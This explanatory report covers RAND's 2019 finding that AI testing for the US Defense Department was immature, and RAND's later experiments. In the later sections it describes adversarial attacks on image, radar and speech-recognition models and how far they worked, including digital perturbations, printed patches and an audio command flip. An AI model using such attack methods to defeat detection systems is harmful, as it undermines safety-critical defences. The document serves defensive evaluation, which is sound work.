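# RAND's assessments of whether the US Defense Department can verify and test AI

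## What Congress asked for and how RAND made its assessment

The RAND Corporation is a nonprofit research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that studies public policy, often for the US Department of Defense. In December 2019 it published *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a broad assessment of how well placed the department was to use artificial intelligence (AI). AI is a loose term for software that does tasks such as recognising objects in images, predicting breakdowns and planning routes. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) judged that the methods for testing AI came nowhere near assuring that it would perform well and safely. They thought the gap was most serious in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill people or cause grave damage.

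That judgement is about the science of testing, which the department shares with every company and university that builds AI. RAND collected much less evidence on the separate question of whether the department's own test offices, ranges and staff are ready for AI, because of what it was commissioned to study and whom it chose to interview.

### Verification, validation, testing and evaluation

RAND groups verification, validation, testing and evaluation under the abbreviation VVT&E ("testing and verification" for short). Verification and validation give a system's designers grounds to trust their design. Engineers commonly take verification to mean checking that a system matches its specification, and validation to mean checking that it does its intended job, though Tarraf and colleagues note that the exact meanings differ from field to field. Later in the process, managers use testing and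 evaluation to check a system against its requirements, and operators and other users rely on them to decide how far to trust it.

The department tests and evaluates systems at two levels. Developmental testing helps engineers during design and confirms that the system meets its technical specifications. Operational testing establishes whether the system is effective and suitable in actual military use. For a program that looks for missile launchers in satellite images, a developmental test might measure what share of the launchers in a set of labelled images the program finds. An operational test would have working analysts use the program with the cloud cover, decoys and deadlines they normally face, and check whether it helps them. RAND deliberately looked beyond both levels to the difficulty of verifying a technology that is still in research, before the stage at which the department's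 large test organisations do most of their work.

### The mandate

Congress ordered the study in section 238 of the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), which became law on 13 August 2018. The section required the Secretary of Defense to coordinate the department's AI work and to name a senior official responsible for it. Subsection (e) gave that official one year to complete a study and report to the defence committees. The study had to review advances in AI relevant to the armed forces and the department's "competitiveness" in the field, and to make recommendations on organisation, recruitment, research investment, data standards and legislation. The subsection does not use the words "testing" or "verification". RAND added testing later, when it worked out what it would have to examine.

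In December 2018, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan asked RAND to do the assessment. Shanahan was the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon had set up that summer to spread AI through the department. He chose RAND himself; Congress required a report but did not specify who should write it, as the trade news site Breaking Defense noted in *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized*. Shanahan was not yet the senior official described in the law. The Pentagon gave him that role only in October 2019, after the interviews were over, and RAND somewhat cautiously describes its study as one "in the spirit of" Section 238(e).

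RAND's National Defense Research Institute, a federally funded research and development centre, did the work. RAND runs four such centres, three of them for the Pentagon, and they produce only studies and analysis. Federal regulations give them more access to official data than ordinary contractors usually get, and in return require them to work objectively and without conflicts of interest. The institute's sponsor is the Office of the Secretary of Defense (RAND's current list calls it the Office of the Secretary of War), and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was part of the same office.

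On 11 January 2019 RAND researchers met the congressional staff who had drafted the provision, and the task narrowed. The staff wanted RAND to examine whether the department was set up to build and buy AI. They did not want the comparison with rival powers that the word "competitiveness" suggests. They already had plenty of reports on AI technologies and their possible uses, so they asked RAND to stay above the level of individual programmes and perhaps to do some "myth busting". The sponsor excluded ethics because the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, was already working on it. Staying above programme level made sense for a strategic review, but it also meant that RAND did not follow any particular AI system through its tests.

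Time was short. Work began on 21 December 2018 against a deadline of 13 August 2019, which Congress's act had fixed. The department obtained an extension to 26 November, and RAND puts the effective study period at nine months. The public release came on 17 December, according to Defense News in *Does the Pentagon have a coherent strategy for AI?*

### How RAND gathered its evidence

RAND deliberately left "AI" undefined. It asked how well the department was placed to build or buy, test, field and sustain a broad family of technologies at scale, meaning throughout the department rather than in scattered pilot projects. The researchers called this the department's posture and divided it into six dimensions. RAND's short summary, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), sets them out as follows.

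| Dimension | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Organisation | Vision, strategy and resources; structures; who has which authority |
| Advancement | Research and development; prototyping; verification, validation, testing and evaluation |
| Adoption | Procurement; fielding and upkeep; new doctrine and procedures |
| Innovation | Internal culture; ways of bringing in outside ideas and people |
| Data | Data as a resource; rules for collection and use; storage and computing |
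| Talent | Skills needed; recruitment and retention; careers |

RAND placed testing in the "advancement" dimension, along with research and prototyping. When it wrote up its findings, it merged that dimension with "adoption" because AI developers repeatedly design, deploy and retrain a system rather than hand over a finished product.

Most of the evidence came from interviews. The team held 68 in government (59 in the department and nine elsewhere) and 34 outside government (25 in industry and nine at universities). Interviews typically lasted about an hour. The researchers brought prepared questions but let interviewees steer towards the topics that interested them. One researcher took notes, and to encourage frankness, nobody recorded the conversation. RAND promised not to name or quote anyone, but it published a list of the interviewees' organisations.

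Outside government, the team approached universities with top-ranked computing and engineering programmes, technology companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, defence contractors, strategy consultants, investment banks and hospitals. It chose banks because they use AI for a wide range of tasks, from the routine to the fast and risky, as the department hopes to. Hospitals were useful because they have long relied on a patchwork of computer systems from different contractors, and because their AI researchers work next to the doctors who will use the results.

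Tarraf and colleagues then sorted several hundred pages of notes using a tree of codes. Testing had a single branch, which split into the department's needs and capabilities and how other organisations make sure that their AI works. They placed that branch under the state of AI as a technology, alongside predictions of what AI would be able to do in future. The study therefore treated testing, from the design stage on, mainly as a technical problem and only secondarily as a matter of the department's institutions.

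Six historical case studies, none of them about military testing, supplemented the interviews. They covered the department's past experience with AI, software development, cyber operations and drones; the "offset strategy" of using technology to make up for an adversary's advantages; and Big Safari, an Air Force programme known for acquiring equipment quickly. RAND colleagues suggested candidates, and the team picked six that it had time for and that together touched on every dimension.

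The remaining part of the study, and the only quantitative one, was a review of the department's AI spending, based on programme-level data behind the president's budgets for 2019 and 2020. RAND put the whole review, including its methods, in an annex that is not public, so outsiders cannot use it to find out how much of the department's AI money went to testing.

Overall, RAND judged the department's posture to be "significantly challenged" on every dimension, despite some positive signs. It did not score the dimensions, so the verdict does not show how far the department fell short on each.

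### What the method could miss

Tarraf and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too broad to be deep, and that each dimension could have filled a study of its own. They also say the sample may be biased, because whom they interviewed depended partly on who was available and willing. They had the most difficulty in industry, where they had wanted to interview more widely. They did not interview the national laboratories, the intelligence agencies or other federally funded research centres. Transportation Command is the only one listed of the combatant commands, which run military operations, so the study had little input from the people who would use AI in combat.

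The most important gap for testing is that the published list of interviewed organisations does not include the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational testing of major weapons for the Pentagon and reports on it to Congress. The armed services' own operational test agencies are missing too. The list does include the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose responsibilities include developmental testing, and a Navy office with "Test & Evaluation" in its title. But the admiral in charge of that Navy office was also chief of naval research and head of the Navy's AI task force, so RAND may well have gone there for reasons other than testing. The researchers also thank J. Michael Gilmore, a former RAND colleague who directed operational testing at the Pentagon until 2017, for "helpful perspectives", but talking to a former director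 does not replace asking the serving staff what ranges, instruments and people they have.

Under "advancement and adoption", RAND describes four obstacles inside the department: doubts about whether its purchasing routes suit AI, little communication between builders and users, reluctance among users, and no agreed way of counting AI spending. None of the four involves the test organisations. RAND does report that testing methods are inadequate everywhere, a problem it calls not unique to the department. So the department's poor mark on this dimension partly reflects a weakness in the science that it could not have fixed by reforming its own offices.

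The possible bias in the sample probably does not undermine the technical judgement much. To assess the state of the technology, RAND drew on published literature, its own staff and interviewees with technical backgrounds, and it did not simply count opinions. For example, many interviewees treated testing AI as the same as testing software, and the team rejected that view. Its members were qualified to do so by their expertise in machine learning, control theory and software engineering, although RAND does not list test and evaluation among their specialities.

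One researcher did all the detailed coding for each dimension, which RAND presents as a way to avoid concerns about whether different coders would agree. This does avoid inconsistency, but it also means that nobody checked whether a second reader would have drawn the same themes from the notes. The report also gives two start dates for the government interviews, 3 April 2019 in the summary and 27 February in an appendix, though this discrepancy doesn't affect the findings.

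The centre that commissioned the study was also the body RAND most wanted to strengthen, and one option was to give it authority over the armed services' AI budgets and staff. Breaking Defense called that recommendation unsurprising and added that RAND, despite its reputation for independence, is not known for challenging the premises of the Pentagon's questions. The premise here was that the department needs AI at scale, which RAND openly lists among its assumptions. RAND also acknowledges that it chooses topics largely in response to requests from clients and grantmakers. Its financial tie to the Pentagon is substantial. GovCon Wire, in *RAND receives 417M DOD policy research support contract*, reported a single $417 million award to the National Defense Research Institute for work up to the end of 2025.

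However, the report harshly criticises the department and also faults the centre. Its complaints that the Pentagon had denied the centre authority and money may have suited Shanahan. It is less clear how he benefited from its criticism that the centre had no five-year plan, that its mission was too vague to base one on, and that the confusion about its purpose "might not be entirely on the part of the audience".

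RAND also sent the draft to an outside reviewer, Frank Kendall, who had been the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer until 2017. Kendall knew the acquisition system from having led it and had no obligation to the new centre, but as a former under secretary he was more of an outsider to RAND than to the department. The three other reviewers were RAND staff, and the acknowledgements thank two of them for helping with the study.

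There is more reason to suspect sponsor influence in RAND's advice about who should hold power in the department than in its finding on testing. The sponsoring office's job was to spread AI quickly, so it had little reason to want RAND to report that nobody could yet assure the safety of the most dangerous applications, even though RAND also proposed that the same office coordinate efforts to fix this.

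## Why RAND judged AI testing immature

Danielle Tarraf and colleagues called testing and verification "nowhere close" to ensuring safety. Engineers could measure how often a program recognised tanks in a set of photographs, but they had no reliable way, in the department or anywhere else, to turn that score into a guarantee of how the program would behave on a battlefield. Tarraf, the lead author, is quoted in FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report* as saying that many AI applications "are not ready yet for prime time in safety-critical systems".

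### Proof, simulation and training data

RAND's technical argument starts with control systems, such as the software that keeps an aircraft level. Engineers have studied these systems for much longer than modern AI, yet Tarraf and colleagues describe verifying even these as a current research topic. Verification usually involves either formal mathematical analysis or extensive simulation.

In a formal analysis, engineers write a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. They state a property that must always hold, such as two drones never coming within 50 metres of each other, and prove that it holds in every situation the model allows, including those nobody thought to test. RAND objects that the technique typically does not scale, because each new component can interact with all the others and the possibilities multiply. Image recognition is an extreme case. A greyscale picture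 of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number more than 24,000 digits long. Proof tools don't have to check the pictures one by one, but they need an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has a formula that picks out all the pictures containing a missile launcher.

Simulation works better for large systems. Engineers can fly a virtual drone through a million missions and count the crashes. But RAND found that simulation had too little theory to establish how much confidence a million runs without a crash should give. The runs cover the situations programmers thought to include, in proportions they chose.

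Both methods can also omit important real-world conditions. A simulation may not include mud on a camera lens, and a proof that assumes an aircraft's sensors always work does not apply when one of them ices up.

Machine learning makes all this harder. To make a program recognise a launcher, developers automatically adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples, rather than writing the rules themselves. Tarraf and colleagues called the verification of such systems "largely uncharted territory". The examples need checking as well as the model, because they largely replace the specification used in ordinary engineering. If every launcher in the training photographs stands on sand, the program may partly learn to detect sand. RAND admits that it uses "verification" loosely here, since it was not yet clear what verifying a data set would involve.

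RAND objected when interviewees equated testing AI with testing software. A software test can confirm that a program multiplies its numbers correctly, but not that they are the right numbers for telling a launcher from a fuel lorry. RAND considered software testing only a small part of the job, and itself an unsolved problem for very long or repeatedly updated programs. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that Congress created, agreed in 2021 that "an entirely new type of T&E will be needed" (T&E is testing and evaluation). The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) repeats the passage.

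RAND's concerns applied even to models that learn once from a fixed data set and then stay the same, not just to futuristic systems that keep learning in the field. These fixed models were brittle, and people could fool them with deliberately altered inputs, a weakness that RAND later studied in experiments. Developers also tended to handcraft deep-learning systems (those using many-layered neural networks) for a single application, so good performance there was weak evidence of good performance elsewhere.

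### Three classes of military AI

Tarraf and colleagues compare two tasks that may look alike to a user. They considered it feasible in 2019 for AI to recognise cats in pictures from the web on a computer in the Pentagon, but thought it might not be feasible for AI to recognise missile launchers in satellite imagery in real time on a battlefield.

RAND explains the difference with four factors: how much control the department has over the environment; how much data, computing power and bandwidth are available; how quickly the system must respond; and how serious a failure would be, including whether recovery is possible. RAND used these factors to sort military AI into three overlapping classes and forecast when each would be ready for use at scale. The years in the table come from the later summary by Tarraf and colleagues.

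| Class | Typical conditions | RAND's examples | Use at scale, counting from 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enterprise | Controlled setting, ample resources, relaxed pace, recoverable failures | Financial and personnel systems, health records | Within five years |
| Mission-support | Between the other two | Project Maven, which helps analysts search drone video; logistics planning | Five to ten years |
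| Operational | Hostile and changing setting, scarce resources, fast pace, grave failures | Patriot and Aegis air defences, the Skyborg prototype for autonomous drones | More than ten years |

The three classes are useful because the four factors usually vary together, but there are exceptions. RAND counts a health-records system as enterprise AI because it runs slowly, in an office, with plenty of data, but its failures can still cause serious harm. If it drops a patient's drug allergy from the file, the patient may die.

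RAND predicted that the department could use recent advances, mainly in deep learning, widely in combat systems only after 2029. It was not predicting when the first operational AI would arrive, since Patriot and Aegis had already been in service for decades. It assumed adequate investment in all three classes from 2019, and it expected some individual systems sooner, perhaps in digital fields such as electronic warfare.

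RAND called the forecast a rough rule of thumb and published no calculation behind it. The five-year steps follow the planning periods its industry interviewees recommended. The order of the classes has better support than the dates. In 15 interviews with federal officials and researchers, technical interviewees placed enterprise AI closest to deployment and operational AI furthest away. In three interviews, people identified easy opportunities in all the classes, but no interviewee expected operational AI to reach scale first.

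### Choosing what to measure

Testers also have to decide what counts as good performance, and a commercial measure may not suit a military task. RAND cites testimony to Congress in December 2018 by Lisa Porter, then a senior Pentagon research official, that commercial search applications favour precision over recall. For a program that looks for missile launchers, these are:

Precision = launchers correctly flagged ÷ all objects flagged

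Recall = launchers correctly flagged ÷ all launchers present

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose testers try two detectors on a set of satellite images that contains 20 hidden launchers.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects flagged | 10 | 60 |
| Launchers found | 10 | 19 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 0 | 41 |
| Precision | 10/10 = 100% | 19/60 ≈ 32% |
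| Recall | 10/20 = 50% | 19/20 = 95% |

Tarraf and colleagues argue that recall matters more than precision when the program supports human analysts. An analyst can look at Detector B's 41 false alarms and dismiss them, but has no reason to look for the ten launchers that Detector A missed. A search company might well prefer Detector A, because its customers notice irrelevant results more than missing ones. Testers often combine precision and recall in an "F1 score", their harmonic mean. Detector A scores 0.67 and Detector B scores 0.48, so anyone who relied on F1 would choose the worse detector for the analysts.

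The choice could reverse if a weapon fired automatically at every flagged object, because Detector B's 41 false alarms would then become attacks on the wrong targets. A test score therefore means little until testers know how people will use the system.

### Monitoring as a substitute

As a practical alternative to verification, several of RAND's industry interviewees suggested monitoring AI systems in real time and stepping in when they go wrong. For example, an online shop can release a new program that recommends products, watch sales, and go back to the old version if they fall.

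Tarraf and colleagues point out that this works only if operators can detect trouble early enough and take the system offline, and if the consequences are manageable. They say these assumptions might not hold for the department, particularly in mission-support and operational AI. They do not explain how each assumption could fail, but some possible reasons can be inferred from their four factors.

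People can detect an error early only if they learn the right answer soon after the system gives a wrong one. In combat, that may take days or never happen. Analysts who check every flagged object will catch false alarms but not the launchers the system missed, because those were never flagged. In a fast engagement they may not have time to check anything, and an enemy who jams communications can cut them off from the system.

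A shop loses some sales when it makes mistakes, but when a missile hits a friendly aircraft, the operators can't undo the damage, however quickly they notice.

Shutting down a system may be dangerous too. If a ship's crew switch off a faulty air-defence system during an attack, they may have nothing to replace it with, so they could reasonably keep using it even when they know it is malfunctioning. Monitoring looks more workable for something like Project Maven, whose processing takes place in the United States, because analysts there could go back to watching the video themselves, though they would still need to realise that the program was missing things.

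### How many trials are enough?

Another approach is to test a system so many times that failures must be rare. The difficulty is the number of trials, as a second illustration shows. Suppose the department wants 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers need enough trials that a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

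(1 − 0.0001)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. This figure comes from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at roughly 3/n after n trials with no failures. If one trial fails, they need about 47,400 trials in total.

RAND had already met this problem with self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that developers would have to drive their cars hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate that the cars were reliable. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the study, uses a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the study's formula, showing with 95% confidence that the cars match that rate would take about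 275 million miles without a death.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* explains that the rule of three also requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure. Thirty thousand nearly identical pictures of one desert are not 30,000 independent trials. Retraining can change the probability of failure because it produces a new model. Tarraf and colleagues note that AI systems in service may need retraining every few days or even every few hours. At 100 trials a day, 30,000 trials would take 300 days, and a model retrained every three days would change 100 times before the test ended.

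Such calculations can overstate how much testing is needed, because they assume no prior knowledge of the system. A researcher made this objection to Kalra and Paddock in a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, arguing that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road and that test mileage should add to the confidence they already have. The objection is fair for cars and would apply to weapons too, but much of that earlier confidence has to come from verifying the design, which RAND thought nobody could yet do properly for machine learning.

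### The interviews and one dissent

RAND's technical interviewees in government largely agreed with its conclusion. In sixteen interviews, participants said that the AI community had no reliable methods for testing and verification, and that existing methods came nowhere near guaranteeing performance in safety-critical situations. Two interviewees said that developers must repeat the tests each time they retrain a model. Another guessed that the big AI companies had better methods they kept to themselves, but Tarraf and colleagues found no support for this among industry interviewees, who also called testing a serious open problem. Five of the seven technical interviewees at universities raised concerns about testing machine learning.

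The figure of 16 does not measure how opinion on testing was divided. Many of the 68 government interviews were with people who worked on budgets, personnel or data, and RAND does not report how many technical interviewees discussed testing without sharing this view.

Only one interviewee thought that the department should take more risks with AI whose safety it could not guarantee. RAND mentions this opinion only in a single clause, but there is a good case for it. Commanders have to compare an unproven system with the alternative, which may be an exhausted crew or nothing at all. RAND accepts in a footnote that failure may sometimes have less serious consequences than "having no capability at all". If a ship has no other defence against a swarm of drones, a system that stops nine out of ten is very valuable. Using AI in the field also produces evidence that laboratories cannot. One industry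 interviewee recommended deploying AI even if it fails, so that it can improve, provided that the first uses are low-risk. More recently, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called for testing that balances opportunity with responsible risk management (CNAS, 2025).

This argument justifies a lower standard of proof in some cases, which can make testing much easier. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than one time in ten, testers need only 29 trials without a failure, instead of the 30,000 needed to meet the stricter standard. But they still need to run those trials under realistic conditions, because commanders cannot judge whether a system is better than nothing without some idea of how often it fails and whether it might attack their own side when it does.

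RAND based its finding on expert judgement and published research, not on new tests of AI systems. The Defense Department's own test specialists have since described similar problems, which makes the finding more credible. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) still warns that "black box" AI components lead to unknown performance in untested situations.

Tarraf and colleagues recommended that every funded AI project include a budget for testing and verification, along with any critically needed test infrastructure. They did not estimate how much of either the department lacked, and the public volume gives no figures for the department's test ranges, test staff or test budgets. FedScoop nevertheless reported that the department's testing "isn't yet up to snuff", though it added that every sector using AI has the same struggle.

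## What RAND's later experiments found

After the 2019 study, RAND researchers trained AI models themselves and measured how the models failed, mostly in work for the Pentagon and the Air Force.

Some of this work dealt with adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an input so that an AI model misreads it. In one well-known demonstration, researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern that made an image-recognition program label it a rifle. In the 2019 interviews, all eight people whom RAND asked about such attacks called them a serious problem. But Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that attacks designed to hide objects from the department's AI pose less risk than academic papers imply.

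RAND researchers imagined a military force searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted communications. In this scenario, AI sorts through the data and people check only what it flags, so the enemy tries to make the AI miss the asset. The researchers finished their work in August 2021, and their results apply to fairly simple models of that period.

### What an attacker needs to know

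The first experiment used CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships. A small neural network labelled 73% of the normal pictures correctly. The researchers then calculated which pixel changes would increase the network's errors, and used them to alter 10,000 pictures it had never seen.

An attacker with a copy of the network can make these calculations directly. Other attackers have to train a substitute and hope that pictures that fool it will also fool the target. The researchers varied how much the attacker knew.

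| What the attacker had | Target's accuracy on altered pictures |
| --- | --- |
| A complete copy of the network | 8% |
| Its design and training data | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so the network was close to useless in every case. Keeping everything secret raised its accuracy by only ten percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest the pictures in CIFAR-10 may be so alike that the substitute ended up very similar to the target. They still advise the department to protect its training data and model parameters (the network's internal numbers), because an attacker without them needs more resources. Blurring the attacker's training pictures raised the target's accuracy only from 18% to 20%.

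The two defences RAND tried had drawbacks. A defender can divide the training data among three networks and keep two in reserve in case someone steals the one in use. But each network then learns from less data, and these networks scored only 10–12% against an attacker who knew nothing about them. Scrambling the pixels before processing made attacks much less effective, but reduced the network's normal accuracy by 20%.

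An enemy could alter pixels like this in wartime only by breaking into the network that carries the images. Zhang and colleagues set this possibility aside, partly because an intruder could do more destructive things. That reason is incomplete, since they also note that an intruder could manipulate the data subtly and keep their access, which a spy might well prefer to causing obvious damage.

### A Jeep in the desert

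The team next tested whether an attack could work without a break-in. They printed "adversarial patches", colourful patterns computed to confuse object detectors (programs that draw a box around each object in a picture and label it). They fixed some patches to a Jeep Wrangler and laid others along its route around a desert property in Kern County, California. A drone filmed the Jeep as they drove it, mostly from 400 feet. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a more technical account of the trial.

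Before going to the desert, the researchers pasted patches digitally into existing overhead images. Zhang and colleagues report that this reduced detection rates to nearly zero for all three of their models. The companion paper's scores, which run from 0 to 1, are less clear-cut. Those for the larger patch were:

| Images used to adapt the model | Precision: normal → patched | Recall: normal → patched |
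| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | 0.05 → 0.02 | 0.12 → 0.03 |
| Aircraft images of cars | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.01 |
| Drone images of a Humvee | 0.71 → 0.02 | 0.77 → 0.73 |

The satellite model barely worked even without a patch. The winner of a public competition on the same kind of images scored 0.28 for precision. The Humvee model's precision fell to nearly zero, but its recall hardly changed, so it still found most of the Humvees, along with many false detections. The recall score counts up to 100 boxes per image, and a working system might discard some of the correct ones as too uncertain. Even so, "nearly zero" describes precision, and recall is the better measure of whether an attack hides something.

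The printed patches did much worse. Hartnett and colleagues could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. Zhang and colleagues report that the patches distracted the models up to an altitude of about 100 feet, where the models still detected the Jeep but marked it as two objects instead of one. Neither account explains the difference, which may reflect what each team counted as success.

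The patches most likely failed because they were printed too small. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents a square 48 metres across. The largest prints were four feet wide, about one-fortieth of that. In a digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its original size cancelled its effect. An enemy cannot choose the height or angle from which a drone will film, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that at realistic distances a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field, which is too big to use with moving vehicles.

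The printing itself was probably not at fault, because close-up phone photographs of the patches still produced false detections.

But the researchers tried only one method of attack, and they made little use of a technique intended to keep patches effective despite changes in size, angle and light. They trained one patch with random changes of size, and it did no better. They used a single desktop computer and trained each model for one to eight hours. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that a much better-funded attacker would also struggle, but they call this conjecture. They did not test ordinary camouflage, so the trial does not show whether it would have worked better.

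Zhang and colleagues also calculate that a patch that worked 99% of the time would not hide a moving vehicle for long. The detector would recognise the vehicle in 1% of frames, which at 30 frames per second is about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, which is unlikely, because consecutive frames are almost identical. A patch that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, so the vehicle could go unseen for much longer.

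### Radar and intercepted speech

Synthetic aperture radar makes images from radar echoes and works at night and through vegetation. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in such images, then simulated metal reflectors, which appear as bright spots. The detector's mean average precision, a combined score for locating and identifying vehicles, fell from 57% to 32% when the reflectors were on the vehicles. Reflectors in random places had no effect. After they retrained the detector on images with reflectors, it scored 56%.

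Zhang and colleagues computed the reflections and added them to composite images rather than testing the attack in the field. Retraining helps only after the defender has noticed the attack. Reflectors are conspicuous, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed to make a system miss things are generally hard to notice.

For intercepted communications, they tested a program that identifies speakers, using Mandarin recordings of 100 people.

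| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
| --- | --- |
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Ordinary static and a lower sampling rate (fewer measurements of the sound per second) disrupted speaker identification more than the sophisticated attack did. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the attack's inventors designed it to fool programs that transcribe speech. It worked very well against transcription. One altered recording of "we plan on retreating" sounded unchanged to a listener, but the program transcribed it as "continue forward".

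This attack requires detailed knowledge of the program and failed when the researchers played the recording into a microphone and sent it by radio. In a separate radio test, even unaltered recordings arrived too noisy for the program to transcribe, so this test shows little about the attack. Zhang and colleagues also cite a newer method from other researchers that succeeded 70–100% of the time over the air in laboratories, and warn that attacks on speech systems may be approaching practical use.

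Reducing the sampling rate by 10%, a change people cannot hear, made the program significantly less accurate. Poor equipment can degrade a recording without anyone intending it, so this result should worry testers even if no enemy attempts an attack.

### Why RAND still thought the risk was low

Zhang and colleagues argue that combining sensors would make attacks harder still, since a printed pattern that fools a camera will not fool radar. They did not build or test a combined system. Their main example is an accident in March 2018, when an Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movements. They conclude that a simple majority vote among sensors may fail, because a situation that causes errors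 in one may cause errors in the others, and that a system should keep tracking an object even when its classification is uncertain. This is sensible advice, but the accident does not show how much protection a well-designed system would give.

RAND's conclusion therefore depends mostly on how difficult and expensive an attack would be for the enemy. To hide something from the AI, an enemy would have to learn about the model, make a physical object that works from unknown distances and angles, and hope that the defender does not notice and retrain the model. Camouflage or radio noise may be cheaper. The researchers also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the attacks' inventors had picked the best examples.

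This argument is compatible with the eight interviewees' concern. The classifier's performance fell from 73% to 8%, so the models are easy to fool when an attacker can control their inputs. RAND is more reassuring about the battlefield, where it claims an enemy would usually struggle to get that control.

The claim does not cover decoys, because Zhang and colleagues studied only attacks that hide objects. They had limited time and resources, and their sponsor preferred this focus. The omission is serious because the digital patches were most reliable at creating false detections. An enemy could use false alarms to waste analysts' time until they stopped trusting the AI. The team also tested only a few of the many possible model designs, and describes its success rates as illustrative, not definitive.

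### When the data go out of date

A model can also fail because the world has changed since its training. The Air Force asked RAND to study what AI cannot do, and the result was a five-volume series, RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, on cybersecurity, aircraft maintenance, wargames and mission planning. In the cybersecurity volume, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) examined distribution shift, which occurs when the data that a system meets in use differ appreciably from the data used to train and test it. In symbols:

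P_training(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

Here x is an input, such as a computer file, and y is the correct answer, such as "harmful" or "harmless". The inputs may change because criminals write new kinds of malicious software. The correct answer for a familiar input may also change, for example when intruders start to misuse a tool that only network managers used before.

Steier and colleagues found distribution shift in standard data sets for detecting network intrusions and malicious software. They recommend dividing a data set into segments to estimate how quickly a model's performance decays, and therefore how long it can be used before it needs complete retraining. As an invented example, suppose a model trained on January's files scores 96% on other files from January, 93% on February's and 90% on March's. If its users need at least 85%, and it keeps losing three points a month, it will last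 (96 − 85) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.7 months. An enemy who introduces a completely new technique could make it obsolete much sooner.

They also recommend statistical checks such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

If 60% of the old files but only 35% of the new ones are smaller than one megabyte, then D is at least 0.25. The test can detect that the new files differ from the old ones, but not whether the model now makes more mistakes. It could also miss an increase in harmful files if the files look the same as before.

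Frequent retraining can also limit how good a model becomes, because developers have less to train on if only recent data are useful. Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) had already recommended in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* that evaluation continue after deployment as part of regular maintenance.

### Spare parts and flight routes

Air Force units deploy with packages of spare parts meant to last 30 days. In the maintenance volume, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) used historical data on the A-10C attack aircraft to compare AI models with the Air Force's existing software for predicting which parts will fail. The AI models made better predictions and were much more cost-effective. But the existing software came quite close to the AI models once the researchers updated it with data, which suggests that much of the improvement came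 from the data rather than from AI.

The comparison used historical data, and it is unclear whether packages based on peacetime failures would be adequate in war. Rare failures may become more common in wartime, and AI was bad at estimating rare failures. Regular retraining could help a model adapt during a war, but the first packages would have to be sent before there was any wartime data.

To compare methods of mission planning, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) simulated aircraft trying to get through enemy air defences. They tested conventional mathematical optimisation against reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Reinforcement learning typically produced worse plans, but it could respond better to changes, such as the sudden appearance of a new threat. A test with fixed threats would not show this advantage. Scholl and colleagues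 recommend using reinforcement learning to suggest route changes in seconds rather than minutes, while human operators review the suggestions and work out better plans. Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, advise the department to understand the limits of reinforcement learning better before relying on it, and to consider starting with small, narrow problems.

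### Matching AI to military problems

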